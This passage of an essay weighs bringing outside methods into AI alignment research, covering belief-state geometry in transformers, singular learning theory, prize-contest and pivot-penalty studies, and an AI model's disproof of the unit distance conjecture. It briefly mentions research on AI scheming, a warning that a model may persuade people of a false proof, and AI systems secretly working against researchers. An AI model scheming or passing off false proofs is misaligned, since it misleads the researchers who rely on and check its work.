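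Another option is for the team, rather than each recruit, to supply the machine-learning knowledge. The scientist who argued that the field's ideas are too correlated suggests pairing outsiders with experts. This takes a lot of time on both sides, so the scientist would first invite outsiders to a few high-level discussions and see who contributes. The group should be large enough to absorb one or two people who don't know the basics, but small enough that the experts don't spend all their time explaining. Some explaining is useful in itself, because experts have to put into plain language what they had taken for granted. A suitable outsider is confident enough to ask naive questions and knows when to keep quiet.

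Pairing answers the first objection better than the others. An expert can tell a physicist that a model leaves out something important about training. But if the experts can't state the problem precisely or recognise a good answer, a partner from another field may not be able to either.

### Machine learning as the missing toolkit

Machine learning was once an unusual background for an alignment researcher. In 2023 Aschenbrenner complained that many alignment researchers did theory with little connection to real machine learning systems. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, and he wanted to bring the best of the larger group into alignment. So he too was arguing for recruiting outsiders, but from machine learning instead of physics.

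One researcher who started working on alignment early, before reading the books that had brought many others to it, recalls arriving with "a different set of tools and intuitions". The main one was a better sense of numerical algorithms, which calculate approximate answers. People who work with them expect a small error at every step and ask whether the errors stay small. Suppose an AI system carries out a plan in 100 steps and each step preserves 99 percent of what people intended. If the losses multiply, about 37 percent is left at the end. Many of the field's older arguments, the researcher found, still worked once they were repaired to allow for errors. The researcher had also learned a great deal from months of conversation with people already in the field, much as the pairing proposal recommends.

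Some critics think that alignment research still neglects academic machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, which studies how computers handle human language. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, rarely take part in the main academic conferences and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. If they are right, some of the methods that alignment researchers lack have already been published in a neighboring field.

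The distrust has been mutual. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Outsiders can also contribute by criticising. Transformer describes a paper by critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this research with work on ape language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity misled scientists. Most papers reporting scheming come from a small, close-knit group who already expected very powerful AI soon, so the critics fear that these researchers read too much into their results.

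Speed is the usual defence of the field's insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, as overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish quickly online, but they don't explain why researchers would fail to read what others have published. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues, common answers were that they were too busy and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

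## What happened when outside methods were tried

The arguments on both sides are mostly predictions about what outsiders would do. But researchers have already tried a few outside methods on neural networks, and others have measured how well people perform outside their own field.

### Computational mechanics

Researchers in the physics of complex systems developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It deals with processes that have a hidden state. An observer sees the symbols a machine prints but not the machine's state, and has to work out from the symbols how likely each state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

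One simple machine prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who joins partway through gives each position a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The first position never prints 1, the second always does, and the third does half the time, so the symbol came from the second position with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also a 1, the two must be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, so the observer knows the position exactly and can predict that the next symbol will be 0.

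The same calculation works for any such machine. Write the belief state as a row of probabilities, η. For each symbol there is a table, T, of the chances that the machine prints that symbol while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees the symbol, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT / (ηT**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. Dividing by ηT**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

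Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. At a corner, the observer is certain of one state, and at the centre all three are equally likely. Each new symbol moves the point. For some processes, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, of the research organisation Simplex, expected to find this pattern inside neural networks, because a network that predicts the next symbol well has to solve the observer's problem. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on the output of a process with three hidden states that prints A, B or C. The network saw only the letters. For each input, the researchers recorded 64 of the network's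 activations, the numbers it computes internally, and calculated the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the three hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the activations that came closest to those probabilities. When they plotted the results, they got a close copy of the predicted fractal.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might produce such a picture by accident, so they ran several controls. They fitted the weights on 20 percent of the data and still found the fractal in the other 80 percent. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the regression put all the points at the centre of the triangle.

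A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. In the 0, 1, random machine, an observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. The observer still gives 0 and 1 equal chances, as before seeing anything, but now also knows that a 0 will come after that. Shai and colleagues tested whether networks represent this extra information, using a process in which many belief states lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's activations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

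The theory did not guarantee this result. Someone at a hackathon had chosen a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear way.

The method was new to interpretability, the prediction was precise, and the researchers could check it because they had built the hidden process themselves. It is less clear that the usual methods had failed, although Shai and colleagues note that interpretability researchers had no agreed definition of the "features" they were looking for. The team needed physics to know which picture to look for, and machine learning to train a network, record its activations, fit the regression and design controls.

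### From toy processes to language models

The 2024 experiments used processes with only three to five hidden states. Natural language would need so many hidden states that the belief state couldn't fit into a network's activations without compression. The researchers also hadn't shown how the network updates the belief state, or that the network uses it.

Later work took up these limits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a theory of how attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier symbols, modifies the ideal updates. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of size. They ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single symbols, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Each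 process had three hidden dimensions. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 10. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost information, networks still started by tracking them separately and added dimensions later.

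In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved on to six openly available language models not trained for the purpose. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a regression could recover the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process.

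The researchers also replaced the belief in the activations with one that a different series of letters would have produced, and the model's predictions shifted to fit the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is better evidence that the models use the beliefs than the regression was, though it is still unclear whether the inserted information affects anything beyond the next letter. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project provided part of their funding.

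*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a series of random letters is still not ordinary text. In ordinary text nobody knows what the hidden states are, so researchers have no correct answer to compare with the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B model for triangles and similar shapes anyway and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did, and none of three random control groups passed this test. Only one of the five, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, also did well when Levinson tried to steer the model's output. He calls the evidence preliminary. The method has worked best where researchers could check the answer, which they mostly can't do for language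 models trained on ordinary text.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to learning. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Textbook statistics assumes that the loss rises like a bowl around one best setting of the parameters. In a neural network, many settings do equally well, and together they form shapes with flat stretches, crossings and sharp points, where the textbook formulas fail.

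The difference shows up even with one parameter, w. Suppose the loss is w² in one model and w⁴ in another. Both are 0 at w = 0. In the first model, the loss stays below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. In the second, it stays below 0.0001 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The theory uses a number, λ, to describe how quickly this range shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second.

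An idealised learner that has seen n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average loss. While n is small, a crude solution with a low λ can beat a more accurate one with a high λ. As n grows, the first term dominates and the learner favours the accurate solution. The theory therefore predicts that a learner can switch solutions partway through learning, which could help explain when a network acquires a behaviour. Real training differs from this idealised learning, so researchers need experiments to test how well the prediction holds in practice.

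Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to apply the theory to alignment, and became head of research at Timaeus. He later co-founded the nonprofit Resolution. In its founding announcement, Resolution describes Timaeus's programme as one of the few in alignment that connect pure theory with practical applications to models with billions of parameters. This is the founders' view of their own work. They also say the theory might show when to intervene in training but can't show what behaviour to aim for.

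Neither method appears to have changed how a company aligns a model that people use. Resolution's founders wrote in June 2026 that no theoretical alignment nonprofit had yet affected deep learning at the scale of the leading models. The belief-state papers published since then are about what networks represent, rather than how to train them to behave well. But both methods yield predictions about real neural networks, unlike MIRI's theorems about programs.

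### Problems posted for anyone to solve

Two examples are too few to show how often outside methods work, and failed attempts attract less attention. A larger sample comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems from 26 firms. In most cases the firms' own scientists had tried and failed, sometimes for years. InnoCentive's staff helped the firms write a two- or three-page problem statement with criteria for success, and then anyone could submit a solution. The average prize was about $30,000. The firms judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them, and accepted solutions to 49 problems, or 30 percent.

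Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had entered and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. The survey asked how far the problem was from the person's field of expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After allowing for factors such as time spent, they found that each step away from the person's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. In one case, a firm could not work out what an abnormality in its toxicology research meant. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field.

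The statistical evidence for this effect is weak. It was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams. The average distance was also only 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of a person's field, so most entrants were not far from their own field. People whose expertise was too distant from a problem probably never entered. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that, beyond some point, distance would become a disadvantage.

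The way people won is closer to Feynman's story. Almost three quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. They didn't need to become toxicologists or change jobs, but they reported spending an average of 112 hours on their entry, compared with 33 for the losers. People who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win. This is slight evidence for knowing one tool thoroughly, as Feynman did, rather than many slightly, as Wentworth prefers.

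All four of Feynman's conditions held, or nearly so, yet 70 percent of the problems remained unsolved.

### Scientists who change direction

*The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, is much less encouraging. It covers millions of scientific papers and patents. It measures how far a scientist has moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier work. The score runs from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap. If a physicist who has only ever cited one physics journal writes a paper that cites it and a machine learning journal equally often, the score is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

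The further scientists moved from their previous work, the less impact their new papers tended to have, as measured mainly by citations. This pattern appeared in nearly every field and has grown stronger over the past five decades. It also held for scientists who moved into Covid-19 research during the pandemic, even though people urgently wanted their help.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what a funder of alignment research wants, since a newcomer's idea could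 be valuable long before many people cite it.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. An InnoCentive entrant receives a well-posed problem and applies a familiar method to it. A scientist who changes direction has to learn a new literature, choose a question, guess which methods will work and persuade strangers that the answer matters. Nobody has screened out the questions that the experts' methods can answer, so the newcomer often competes with experts at what they do best.

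The Nature paper also describes how well scientists typically do, while a contest needs only one good entry. Each InnoCentive problem attracted about ten submissions, or some 1,640 in all. Of these, 75 won, or about 1 in 22, which was enough to solve 30 percent of the problems. The entrants bore the cost of failed submissions, so the firms paid nothing for them, whereas a funder who hires outsiders full-time pays for the failures too.

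Most recruits to alignment have to change direction, so the pivot penalty is probably the better guide to how an average recruit will do. Posting problems would be cheaper than recruiting people where someone can state the problems precisely, and Levine's open problems for mathematicians are a step towards this. But a funder would need full-time recruits for the problems that people can't yet state precisely, and the InnoCentive results give little reason for optimism about those.

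### AI models and rare methods

The man at Chicago needed Feynman because nobody else there had thought of differentiating under the integral sign. Today he could ask an AI model trained on textbooks from every branch of mathematics. In May 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has only 4 others at distance 1, but it has 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 at distance 1. Erdős chose better distances for larger grids, which made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for large enough n, the number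 of pairs would stay below n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1.

The model found arrangements of n points in which the number of pairs at unit distance grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which the power is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 is tiny, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

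The proof used methods from another branch of mathematics, algebraic number theory. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from a series of larger and larger number systems, and then projected them onto the plane. The proof relied on a theorem from 1964 that such a series can continue forever while one key measure of the systems' complexity stays bounded. Erdős had already applied some number theory to the problem by using sums of two squares, but letting the number systems grow was new.

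Solving the problem took more than knowing the theorem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a human would have needed to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who later joined OpenAI, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" and didn't get anywhere. He had suitable tools but, unlike the model, didn't keep trying an approach that seemed likely to fail.

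Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, believes the group could have found a counterexample themselves with a similar amount of effort. But before the model's proof, nobody had a reason to bring those particular experts together to work on it. Daniel Litt thinks the result may show that mathematics has missed some good work because of specialisation. If they are right, the case for bringing in other methods was sound, and a machine could act on it more easily than people could.

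This lowers the value of someone whose main asset is a rare but published method. A researcher with a well-posed problem can have a model try hundreds of methods before looking for a person who knows another. This helps most when people can check the answer. Wood warns that it may often be easier for a model to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and in alignment the mistake might go unnoticed.

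Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of its research, including informal mathematics and experiments, with models from different families checking each other's work. The founders argue that theory makes this safer, because a false result would have to get past both a mathematical argument and an experiment. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but add that their proofs will concern simplified models, so even a correct proof will leave some doubt. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't secretly working against them.

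The founders worry mainly about judgement, such as deciding which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. They suspect that the hardest part of mathematics is choosing good definitions. In June 2026 they thought AI models were clearly worse at these judgements than the best human researchers, so they want to hire experienced people with good research taste and don't currently plan to take on early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring.

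Shai and Riechers contributed this kind of judgement when they saw that a theory about observers of chaotic systems applied to neural networks. A model could have found the update rule, which was already in the literature. Their valuable step was to ask whether a transformer's activations would contain the fractal, and to recognise that an experiment could settle the question.
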